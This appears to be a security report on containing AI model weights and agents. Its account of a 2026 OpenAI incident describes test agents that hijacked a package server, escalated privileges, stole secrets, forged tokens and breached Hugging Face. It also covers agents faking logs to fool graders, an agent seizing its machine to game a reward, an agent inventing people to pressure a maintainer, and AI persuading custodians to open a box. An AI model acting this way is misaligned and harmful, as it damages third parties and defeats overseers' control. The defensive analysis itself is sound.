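If OpenAI had run these tests on a network with no outside connection, the agents would not have harmed Hugging Face, the customer of the cloud company Modal whose test system they hijacked as a relay, or the person whose storage account they used to pass files. Disconnecting only the package server would have left a route to the internet through a separate web cache, which OpenAI provided for tasks that needed web pages. On 26 May some agents got online through this cache and wrote files to Hugging Face with credentials that users had exposed.

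Isolation would not have prevented the unauthorized messages. Agents needed only the credential OpenAI had given them to leave notes, and they started doing so two weeks before they first got the server to contact the internet. The takeover on 26 June used only that credential and a flaw in the server.

Later steps relied more on the internet. On 13 July agents staged part of their attack in the outside storage account. On 19 July they retrieved a published method for exploiting the operating-system flaw and adapted it to their machine. An air gap would have made these steps harder, but perhaps not by much, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws themselves. An isolated network may also run older software, with more known flaws that a model could have learned about in training.

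After gaining administrator rights on 19 July, agents created cloud load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to internal machines, and so potentially exposed part of OpenAI's network. The air gap would also have blocked this step completely, because no command can connect a network to the internet without a physical link.

It is less clear what the agents would have tried to do offline. Online, they read the paper and code behind the test. They learned from these how to work out the answers, but also came to believe that a grader would check whether they had found the answers legitimately. Because of this belief, many were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Offline, the agents might have had neither the answers nor the mistaken belief, and might have given up sooner.

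They might also have put more effort into whatever they could still reach. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on an imitation social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of its machine, changed the time, and was rewarded for succeeding. The task did not require the internet. Operators of an isolated store should expect more impossible tasks than usual, because many ordinary instructions assume that a website or an online file is available. Checking tasks for such assumptions, and rewarding models for reporting that they cannot finish, would give models one less reason to probe the network.

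### Barriers inside the network

*Air-Gapped*, an infographic for executives, advises owners to contain the damage once something crosses the boundary. OpenAI likewise assumes in its new design that any one task, service or machine may already be compromised.

Adding such barriers to a working laboratory is expensive and delays research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and a significant number of other research jobs paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A new store could avoid some of this expense and delay by separating its systems before anyone depends on shared ones.

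#### A separate network for each task

If each task has its own network, a compromised task can reach only its own machines. OpenAI's sandboxes already did much of this, so separation would have mattered most at the package server. Each task could have had its own read-only copy of the approved packages. Agents could not have left notes there, and they could not have used it to get online, because a fixed copy doesn't need to fetch anything. There would also have been no shared server to take over.

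This would be fairly easy on an air-gapped network, where new packages already have to go through staging and people can distribute them in batches. Several sandboxes on one machine can read the same disk, as long as none can write to it and no shared cache or log shows one agent what another has requested. The drawback is that an agent that needs a package missing from the approved set has to wait for the next batch or stop.

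Separation is harder when tasks have to exchange results. A researcher who runs 200 experiments wants to compare them, so all 200 networks have to connect to a system that collects the results, which is another shared internal service. That system should accept results and send nothing back, preferably over one-way links. Experiments that need feedback while they are running can't work this way, so somebody has to approve and maintain an exception for them.

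Maintaining such rules takes continuing work. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, guidance on dividing up internal networks, calls for working groups from across an organization to write the access rules, and for an inventory of all approved systems. StandICT.eu's summary of a standard for creating isolated networks on demand says the military procedures behind the standard are more secure but "thought to be very difficult to use". If following the rules takes too long, staff have a strong incentive to create the shortcuts that the rules are meant to prevent.

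#### Fewer rights for each account

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its work requires. The agents' shared account nominally had few rights, since its purpose was to install packages. But installing packages also let agents write to the server's storage, and the token flaw gave the account administrator rights. Limiting the agents' rights would therefore not have been enough to prevent the takeover.

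Narrower credentials would have limited the damage afterwards. On 19 July, agents took credentials from one compromised machine and used them to read the 956 secrets. If those credentials had opened only the ten secrets the machine needed for its own jobs, the agents would have obtained about 1 percent as many. Credentials for security monitoring should certainly not be available from a machine that is supposed to be monitored.

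Least privilege is difficult because someone has to know what every job needs. Engineers often discover a missing right only when a job fails, and the quickest fix is to give the account broad access. To make least privilege work, an owner has to accept some failed jobs and have someone available to grant missing rights promptly. The SL5 draft's two-person rule for the weights slows work further, but it also means a single stolen account is not enough to reach them.

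#### Credentials that expire

A standing credential works until somebody revokes it. A safer system issues a separate credential for each task and lets it expire when the task ends. With such credentials, OpenAI's server log would have shown more clearly which agent took each action, and staff could have cut off one agent without interrupting the rest. The rebuilt server was less safe in one respect, because on 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

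Making credentials expire does not stop someone who can create new ones. After stealing the server's signing key on 13 July, the agents could forge a token at any time, and the key still worked six days later. The signing key, like the key to the weights, belongs in separate hardware that never releases it. Staff also need to replace any key that an intruder might have used, even if this briefly locks everybody out.

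The system that issues short-lived credentials becomes a shared internal service too. Every task depends on it, so a failure can stop the whole laboratory. An intruder who controls it can also impersonate anyone. It therefore needs stricter protection than the package server had, and should only issue credentials.

#### Monitoring inside the boundary

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for its retrospective reviews. A new kind of incident might be harder to recognize.

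An alert also has to lead to action. The 27 June alert was accurate, and responders correctly identified its source, but the test continued. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the June alert as that severe, this rule should have stopped the test.

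Records that a compromised machine keeps about itself are unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a command or its result. The examples were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automated grader, but the same technique could mislead a security team. Copies of the logs should go over a one-way link to a separate system, where agents cannot edit them. An agent can still falsify an entry before the machine sends it, which is another reason to measure network traffic independently.

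Monitoring takes staff time even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. At 30 minutes per alert, the 20 false alarms would take 10 hours of skilled work a day, and someone has to be on duty at night. Monitoring also takes computing power. METR used about $400,000 of AI processing to investigate roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, or about $300 each. Routine monitoring should cost far less than such detailed investigations, but on an air-gapped network the monitoring models have to run inside, on chips that researchers could otherwise use.

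## The people who hold access

Barriers inside an isolated network can contain an AI agent, but some people must still be able to enter the building, approve transfers and change the rules. An air gap makes these people more important, because data crosses it only when a person carries it. Some of them may act against the owner for money, out of conviction or under threat. Others may mean well but do something harmful because the program they guard has persuaded them to.

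### Leaks from classified networks

One of the best-known leaks of US secrets came from a network that the government kept apart from the public internet. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet, a network for secret material. Her job required access to the network, and her workstation could write to ordinary discs. She carried the files out and later sent them to WikiLeaks over the internet. The authorities learned what she had done from an online acquaintance she had told, not from an alarm.

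Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had worked as a system administrator with access to far more than an ordinary analyst could see. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents from the agency's internal networks. US officials have estimated that he copied more than a million, a figure he disputes. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a colleague typed a password at Snowden's computer without knowing that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

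Isolation did hinder outsiders, since a hacker abroad would have needed an accomplice or an infected drive to get the same files. It also forced Manning and Snowden to use an authorized terminal and carry something out of the building. But both had permission to be there, and a disc or memory card is easy to hide.

The weights of a large AI model would have been harder to take than the diplomatic cables, which the *Guardian* reported in 2010 came to 1.6 gigabytes of text. A 70-gigabyte model is 44 times as large, and a 2-terabyte model 1,250 times. However, a limit based on the size of the weights would not have protected the cables. RAND's limit on portable media for a 2-terabyte model is 20 gigabytes, enough to hold all the cables twelve times. A laboratory's research notes are much closer in size to the cables than to the weights, so the laboratory needs a separate, lower limit for staff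 who handle the notes.

The US government tightened its rules after each leak. The Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet machines after Manning's arrest. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators and announced it would cut their number by 90 percent.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A more recent case did not depend on access to a protected network. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged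 him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. He had worked at the company since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

Somebody installed a listening device in an OpenAI conference room that had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras showed an OpenAI engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

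The engineer pleaded not guilty in November. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), the charge carries up to five years in prison, a judge approved his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, and his trial is due to begin in January. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had ended. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

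An air gap would not have stopped the device from recording, whoever planted it. The SL5 draft lets nobody be alone in its Red Zones, which makes it harder to hide a device there. But Thiergart and colleagues define the opposite, a Black Zone, as an area with no network path to protected information. A meeting room without a terminal could count as a Black Zone even if researchers discussed their best ideas there every day. An owner who wants to protect ideas as well as weights should decide which conversations belong in a Red Zone, whatever equipment the room contains.

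### Vetting and its limits

The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Checks, monitoring and restrictions increase with the level.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, and a new check every 18 months |
| 2 | The same type of agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at level 1 |
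| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, and notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring of their work on closed systems, restrictions after they leave, and a new check every 13 months |

Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including a level 4 engineer or a supplier's technician, needs a level 5 escort at all times, and the company logs everything they do. Two authorized people must always be present, so a repair may occupy two custodians until it is finished. This is another reason to keep the store simple and leave failed chips in place.

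The background form is modelled on the one used for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may legally use. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough for Security Level 5. A government could help through classified contracts, information sharing, or new legal powers for companies. Nevo's proposal for a national programme to reach Level 5 also includes personnel security.

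Government help would be most useful against a foreign agent, because an intelligence service may know about contacts that no employer could discover. It would help less with someone whose views change after they pass every check. Manning and Snowden both held top-secret clearances and, by their own accounts, acted out of conviction, which is hard to predict from a person's debts, travel or foreign relatives.

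Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes. NIST's catalogue of controls, which the draft quotes, cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records this way raises privacy concerns. In an AI laboratory, monitoring can also discourage safety complaints, although the owner needs staff to object if a model behaves dangerously. An employee who keeps objecting may look much like a disgruntled one, and if colleagues see that complaints lead to suspicion, they will make fewer. The person who investigates insider threats should therefore not also receive safety complaints.

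### What two-person rules can prevent

The SL5 draft bans anyone from being alone in a Red Zone (two-person integrity) and requires two approvals (dual authorization). Together, these rules should prevent one dishonest custodian from copying the weights while nobody is watching.

Suppose a store has 20 custodians, and each has a 1 percent chance in a given year of becoming willing to steal the weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is:

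1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18 percent

The chance that at least two are willing is:

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 1.7 percent

On these invented figures, requiring two people reduces the risk by a factor of about eleven. The two would also have to find each other, and either would risk exposure by raising the subject with an honest colleague.

NIST suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to make collusion harder. Twenty custodians can form 190 pairs. If the store chose a pair at random for each of three daily shifts, two particular conspirators would work together about once every two months. A supervisor who could change the schedule might pair them much sooner, so whoever sets the schedule also needs to be monitored.

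These calculations assume that custodians turn dishonest independently. A foreign intelligence service can approach one after another until it finds someone willing. Suppose a fifth of those it approaches agree, half of those who refuse report it, and the operation ends at the first report. Out of every ten people approached, two would then agree and four would report it, while the other four would refuse and keep quiet. The chance of getting one recruit before the first report is:

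2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/3

The chance of recruiting two people is about 11 percent, so a two-person rule now reduces the risk by a factor of only three. If everyone who refused reported the approach, the chance would fall to 4 percent. The store therefore benefits greatly from making reporting easy and never punishing employees for being approached.

Coercion is worse, because it can work on loyal people. Someone who threatens two custodians' families may get both approvals, and the custodians may be too afraid to report it. Requiring approval from a third person in another city would make this harder, as would waiting a day between approving a transfer and carrying it out. Both measures would also slow legitimate work. NIST warns about dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response, and an emergency planner may not be able to wait for a third approval.

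Two-person rules also fail when the second person is careless. If a custodian approves whatever a trusted colleague asks for, only one person is judging the request. If the NSA's account is right, the colleague who typed a password at Snowden's computer was being helpful, not dishonest. The rules also do little to restrain an owner who can replace both custodians.

### The boxing argument

A custodian who copies the weights for money knows that this breaks the rules, but one misled by the program may believe that opening the boundary is right.

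Writers on AI safety call the confinement of a powerful AI "boxing". Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued against it in 2002 on the grounds that "humans are not secure". A sealed system is useful only if somebody reads what it produces, and a mind much more capable than a human could choose its words so that the reader would want to let it out. Better locks would not help, because the reader could open them.

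In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a stricter version, in which AI is developed inside a simulated world that no information leaves. But its makers would have to observe the system to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out. Chalmers also wanted to limit what the system could learn about the outside world, because that knowledge might help it manipulate people. It is too late to take this precaution with current language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

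In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They thought an oracle would probably be safer than an AI acting freely in the world, but still dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who questioned it. They suggested precautions such as restricting the form of its answers and resetting it between questions so that it could not build on earlier conversations.

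The boxing argument depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that some sequence of words would persuade a careful person to open the boundary, and that the AI could find it. Nobody can test this with a superhuman AI before building one. The second is that the person reading the words has the power to open the boundary. The owner has some control over this.

#### The role-played experiments

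Yudkowsky tried to make the first assumption more plausible with a game. One person played the AI and another played its gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI player won if the gatekeeper voluntarily let the AI out. The gatekeeper could use any argument or just keep refusing. The AI player could not offer real money or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in. He wrote down the detailed rules after these games, but says he followed the rules for the AI player in both.

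According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky won the first two games and one of three later ones, or three of five in total. The five games were far from a random sample, because Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

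Others have since played the AI box game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as gatekeeper and another as the AI. Only the win as the AI supports the claim that an AI player can persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Tuxedage also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and changed them, so the results are not directly comparable to Yudkowsky's.

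The games show that an ordinary person, using only text, has sometimes changed the mind of someone who had resolved not to give in. This is evidence that a firm decision is not enough protection. The games show much less about how or how often this would happen in a real store. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check whether an argument would have worked outside the game. A gatekeeper who gave in lost a few dollars, not a job or control of a dangerous machine. A gatekeeper might also have thought that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously, and the published rules do not clearly forbid the AI player from appealing to this.

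Yudkowsky said he kept the winning argument secret because people who read it would say that it wouldn't have worked on them, and would miss the point that some other argument might. That is a fair point about overconfidence, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning which defences failed. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right.

The rules also leave out important parts of a real store. Each game had one gatekeeper who could release the AI alone, which made the AI's task easier than it would be under the SL5 draft, which requires two people for sensitive operations. The rules also made the task harder, because the AI player could not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful design or give the AI limited internet access. A real program might not need to ask for release if it could persuade an engineer to approve a harmless-looking diagnostic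 link. Yudkowsky suggested later versions with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a judge who would decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted a dangerous gift from the AI. These would be better tests, especially if the transcripts were published.

### Measurements of AI persuasion

Researchers now have far better evidence about ordinary persuasion than the games provide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

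Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Of the participants who had initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

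In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after speaking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional canvasser. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again a median of 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one.

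#### Whether custodians would respond in the same way

No one can convert these numbers, such as a 14-point shift on a scale, into the chance that a custodian will open the store. A person loses almost nothing by changing a stated opinion about policy, and very little by donating £1. A custodian knows the rule in advance, needs another person's approval to open the store, and risks dismissal or prosecution for doing so. Custodians who expect the program to be manipulative may also treat a plea for release as a warning sign.

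Knowledge may give some protection against persuasion, though perhaps not much. In the policy experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The participants were online volunteers with no training in resisting manipulation. The only comparable incident from 2026 is encouraging but proves little. An AISI test agent invented several people to pressure an open-source maintainer, and he still refused its code.

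Other differences make custodians more vulnerable. They might work with the same model for years and come to trust it because it is usually right. They may also depend on its expertise, so that nobody on duty can tell whether an urgent repair it recommends is necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

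Averages can also mislead an owner, because a program may need to persuade only one or two custodians, rather than the average one, and only for the few minutes that an approval takes. The fading of persuasion after ten months is therefore less reassuring. A mandatory delay might give a custodian time to reconsider and consult someone else, but the persuasion experiments do not show how long it should be.

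### Restricting questions and answers

The most direct defence against persuasion is to limit how much the program can say. A one-word answer cannot contain a long emotional appeal or a detailed false argument. An oracle's yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a 500-word answer takes up about 24,000 bits.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a milder limit. They restricted an AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, to match the human debaters. Without the limit, it had replied almost immediately with nearly 300 words. The limit cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. But those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the limit reduced the AI only to the level of very good human persuaders. Tighter limits might reduce its influence further, especially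 if they also covered the number of messages.

Limiting each answer protects less if people can keep asking questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities, just over a million. That is too little for a persuasive essay, but enough to steer someone choosing among a long list of plans. The owner therefore has to limit the whole series of questions, preferably with all of them written before anyone sees the first answer. Resetting the model between questions, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, makes it harder for the model to plan across them.

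How much this reduces the model's usefulness depends on the work. The emergency planner could give the model four possible routes for hospital supplies and ask it to choose one. The answer would need only two bits, and the planner could check the roads independently. But the model could not suggest a fifth route or explain that a bridge on the chosen one was likely to flood. A laboratory that wanted research code would get almost nothing from a program limited to yes and no. Allowing long answers only if software can check them, as it can a mathematical proof, would preserve more of the value, but software cannot check most advice.

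A less burdensome measure is to separate the people who read the answers from the people who control the boundary. A planner who consults the model about roads does not need the power to connect a cable, so that power can be left to custodians who do not consult it. A program that persuaded the planner would then still need someone to carry its argument to two custodians, who could insist on a written reason and an independent check. This separation is hardest to maintain during repairs, when the engineers who understand the system may want the model's help to fix it. The owner could require them to use a different, less capable model for that work.

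## One central copy or several

Centralization and isolation are separate choices, although the need for guards, custodians and shielded rooms at each building that holds a model is a strong practical argument for having only one. A company that serves all its customers from one data centre has a central copy that is fully connected. RAND's proposed question-answering buildings could stand in several cities, each with no network connection. Microsoft isolated one copy of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, but this did not centralize the model, because other copies also served the public.

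"Central" can also refer to ownership. Five sites run by one company are under central control, while a single building could hold a model that five governments own jointly. The number of copies mainly affects the risk of theft and loss, and the number of owners mainly affects the risk of misuse.

### Theft against loss

In its 2024 study, RAND asks companies to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, starting at the second of its five security levels. It calls this a prerequisite for many other controls, since nobody can watch or lock a copy they have lost track of. A single badly guarded copy also defeats good security everywhere else. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to perhaps the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.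 If each site needs 20 custodians, keeping copies at five sites gives 100 people access.

Suppose that each site has a 2 percent chance of theft in a given year and a 1 percent chance of destruction. These figures are invented, but they show how the two risks move. One site faces exactly those odds. With five full copies, a thief needs to succeed at only one site:

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6 percent

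The owner loses the model only if all five sites are destroyed:

0.01<sup>5</sup> = 1 in 10 billion

| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of total loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 1% |
| Two full copies | 4% | 0.01% |
| Five full copies | 9.6% | 0.00000001% |
| Five shares, any three of which rebuild the file | 0.008% | 0.001% |

The second copy provides most of the useful protection against loss. The third, fourth and fifth each reduce an already tiny risk of loss but add almost 2 percentage points to the risk of theft.

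Even the second copy may not be worth having. It cuts the chance of loss by 0.99 percentage points but raises the chance of theft by 1.96, so it reduces the expected damage only if a theft would do less than about half as much damage as a loss. For a commercial model that cost $200 million to train, and that the owner could train again, this means a theft would have to cost less than about $100 million. A model that could help someone build a weapon would probably do far more damage than that if stolen, which favours a single copy. A second copy is easier to justify for an emergency service, because losing the model during a flood could cost much more than retraining it.

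### Splitting the file

An owner can reduce both risks at once by dividing the secret. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and it rests on simple geometry. Through any three points with different horizontal positions there is exactly one curve of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*<sup>2</sup>. The owner makes *a* the secret number, chooses *b* and *c* at random, and gives each of five sites one point on the curve. Any three sites can work out the curve and read off *a*. Two sites learn nothing, because for every possible value of *a* there is a curve that passes through both their points. (Real systems use arithmetic with a fixed range of whole numbers, which makes this exact.)

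Short data is easiest to split, so the owner encrypts the weights, divides the 256-bit key into five shares, and stores one share and a copy of the encrypted file at each of five sites. For a 2-terabyte model, the copies take up 10 terabytes. The owner can reduce the total to 3.3 terabytes by splitting the encrypted file into five pieces, any three of which can restore it.

A thief now has to succeed at three or more sites in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three sites from five, and five ways to choose four, so the chance is:

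(10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98<sup>2</sup>) + (5 × 0.02<sup>4</sup> × 0.98) + 0.02<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.008 percent

The owner loses the model if three sites are destroyed, because the two remaining shares are not enough to reconstruct it. The same formula, with 1 percent in place of 2 percent, puts the chance of this loss at about 0.001 percent. Theft is roughly 250 times less likely than with a single copy, and loss is 1,000 times less likely.

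This result assumes that the sites fail independently, and they often won't. They may share storage software, a supplier or an administrator. A 0.5 percent chance each year that one such weakness opened all five sites would raise the risk of theft to about 0.5 percent, some 65 times the figure in the table. To get the full benefit, an owner would need different equipment and staff at each site, and a rule that nobody may enter more than one.

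Stolen shares also stay useful over time, so someone who takes one this year and two more over the next decade has the key. On the same assumptions, the chance of losing at least three shares to theft within ten years is 4.6 percent. Issuing new shares of the same key every year, from a new random curve, and destroying the old ones lowers the ten-year risk to about 0.08 percent, because old and new shares do not combine.

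The larger limitation is that splitting protects a program only while it is stored. To run a model, the owner must bring three shares together in one place, which then holds everything a thief needs. If that place has the original 2 percent yearly risk, spread evenly over the year, one week of running adds a risk of 0.04 percent, about five times the risk of a whole year in split storage. Protecting a running model therefore depends on the hardware. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked chips that keep data encrypted during use fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

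Strict key rules meant to prevent theft can also make loss more likely. At Level 5, RAND bars any alternative way to recover a key. An owner who followed that rule and lost three key shares could have five perfect copies of the encrypted file and be unable to read them.

### What guarding one file cannot cover

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, and a rival may train an equivalent without stealing anything. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. If it kept falling at that rate, to roughly a third each year, and computing prices stayed the same, a model that cost $200 million in computing to train would cost about $22 million two years later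 and $7 million after three. Many more organizations could then afford to train an equivalent model, even if the original had stayed secret.

How soon they do so depends partly on what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights can sit on one secured server, but know-how "resists centralization" because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Their report lists 44 ways to steal it. Six of these, including watching somebody's screen and drawing a researcher into conversation, add to RAND's earlier work on weights.

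Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The 20 experts also judged that even the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could get leaks from former employees.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can be used for every later model if the thief supplies the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to be more helpful. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. They also mention DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones partly thanks to new methods. Those methods reduced DeepSeek's costs,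 but it still spent heavily. Its well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

RAND's main defence is to divide the knowledge among people, much as an owner divides a key among sites. At the highest level, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. Staff may not work remotely, their travel is restricted, and some might live on site. These rules hinder research, because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts largely agreed that such measures were necessary to defend against a state and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether any company's secrets justified them.

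Guarding the file still gains time, and it denies the model to anyone who lacks the means to train one. But in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in the late 2010s that even perfectly confining the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not stop others from learning to build their own. By AGI they meant AI that exceeds human ability at every intellectual task. They expected some people to release theirs, so they wanted society to make its computers secure against such systems whether or not the first one stayed confined.

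### Who controls the only copy

A single closed store gives its owner sole use of whatever is inside. This hardly matters if the model is no better than what everyone else has, but if it is far better, the owner's use of it may be a greater danger than theft.

People who try to seize power normally need many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. AI that could do their work would remove many of those chances to refuse or warn. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military authority. That person need not be the official owner, because an engineer could have built in a backdoor. The paper quotes *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes an extreme case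 in which one person has millions of superintelligent systems helping them.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because it judged the model too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post from that May, argues that such a model makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because a smaller group could carry out targeted disruption. The post infers this from the model's abilities, and nobody has attempted anything of the kind with it.

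An air gap does little to restrain an owner like this. The owner can carry out plans, propaganda and malicious code through the approved channel, and a limit of 50 gigabytes a month still allows more than eight billion words. Isolation may even help the owner by hiding what they are doing, because outsiders cannot query the model to test which requests it will carry out, and the records of its use are inside the building.

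Sole control is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. It finds that neither concentrated nor wide access is "automatically safe". For an isolated store, the corrections would be inspectors, courts and staff who object, so the owner's power depends heavily on whether they can find out what the model is being asked to do.

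An owner can let outsiders check the model and its use without connecting the store to a network. Inspectors could test the model inside the building, and a one-way link could send records of its use to an outside body. Each measure adds a security risk, because inspectors are additional insiders and the records may contain secrets. *AI Security Priorities* lists protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh, one place above the secure weight module.

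### The case for several systems and the case for one

Peterson and colleagues oppose centralized solutions in general. Their main argument is against the hope that designers could give one all-powerful AI the right goals. If people had enough control over the first such system to choose its goals, they could also prevent it from taking over, and they should use that control to spread the technology among many parties, whose systems would serve different ends and keep one another in check. The designers would then not have to decide what humanity ultimately wants.

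Peterson and colleagues take as their model the US Constitution, whose framers tried to avoid tyranny rather than design an ideal government. James Madison deliberately set institutions against each other and accepted that they would be slower and less efficient. Peterson and colleagues think the same trade-off is worth making with AI, because the worst outcomes are so much worse than the disappointing ones.

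The proposal relies on secure computers and real diversity, both of which are hard to get. Systems that can break into each other are poor at keeping each other in check, yet Peterson and colleagues admit that a security mechanism is very unlikely to be adopted if it makes software even 3 percent more costly. Diversity matters because most of the agents that joined forces in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were copies of one model. Five sites that run the same weights therefore protect against fire but provide no checks and balances, which would require different models under different owners.

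A single system has fewer places to guard and is easier to shut down. The owner of a single copy can stop it by cutting the power in one building and can delete it by destroying the drives there, provided that no forgotten checkpoint survives elsewhere. With five full copies, the owner must act at all five sites. With five shares, destroying any three is enough to delete the system. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single AI project, concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

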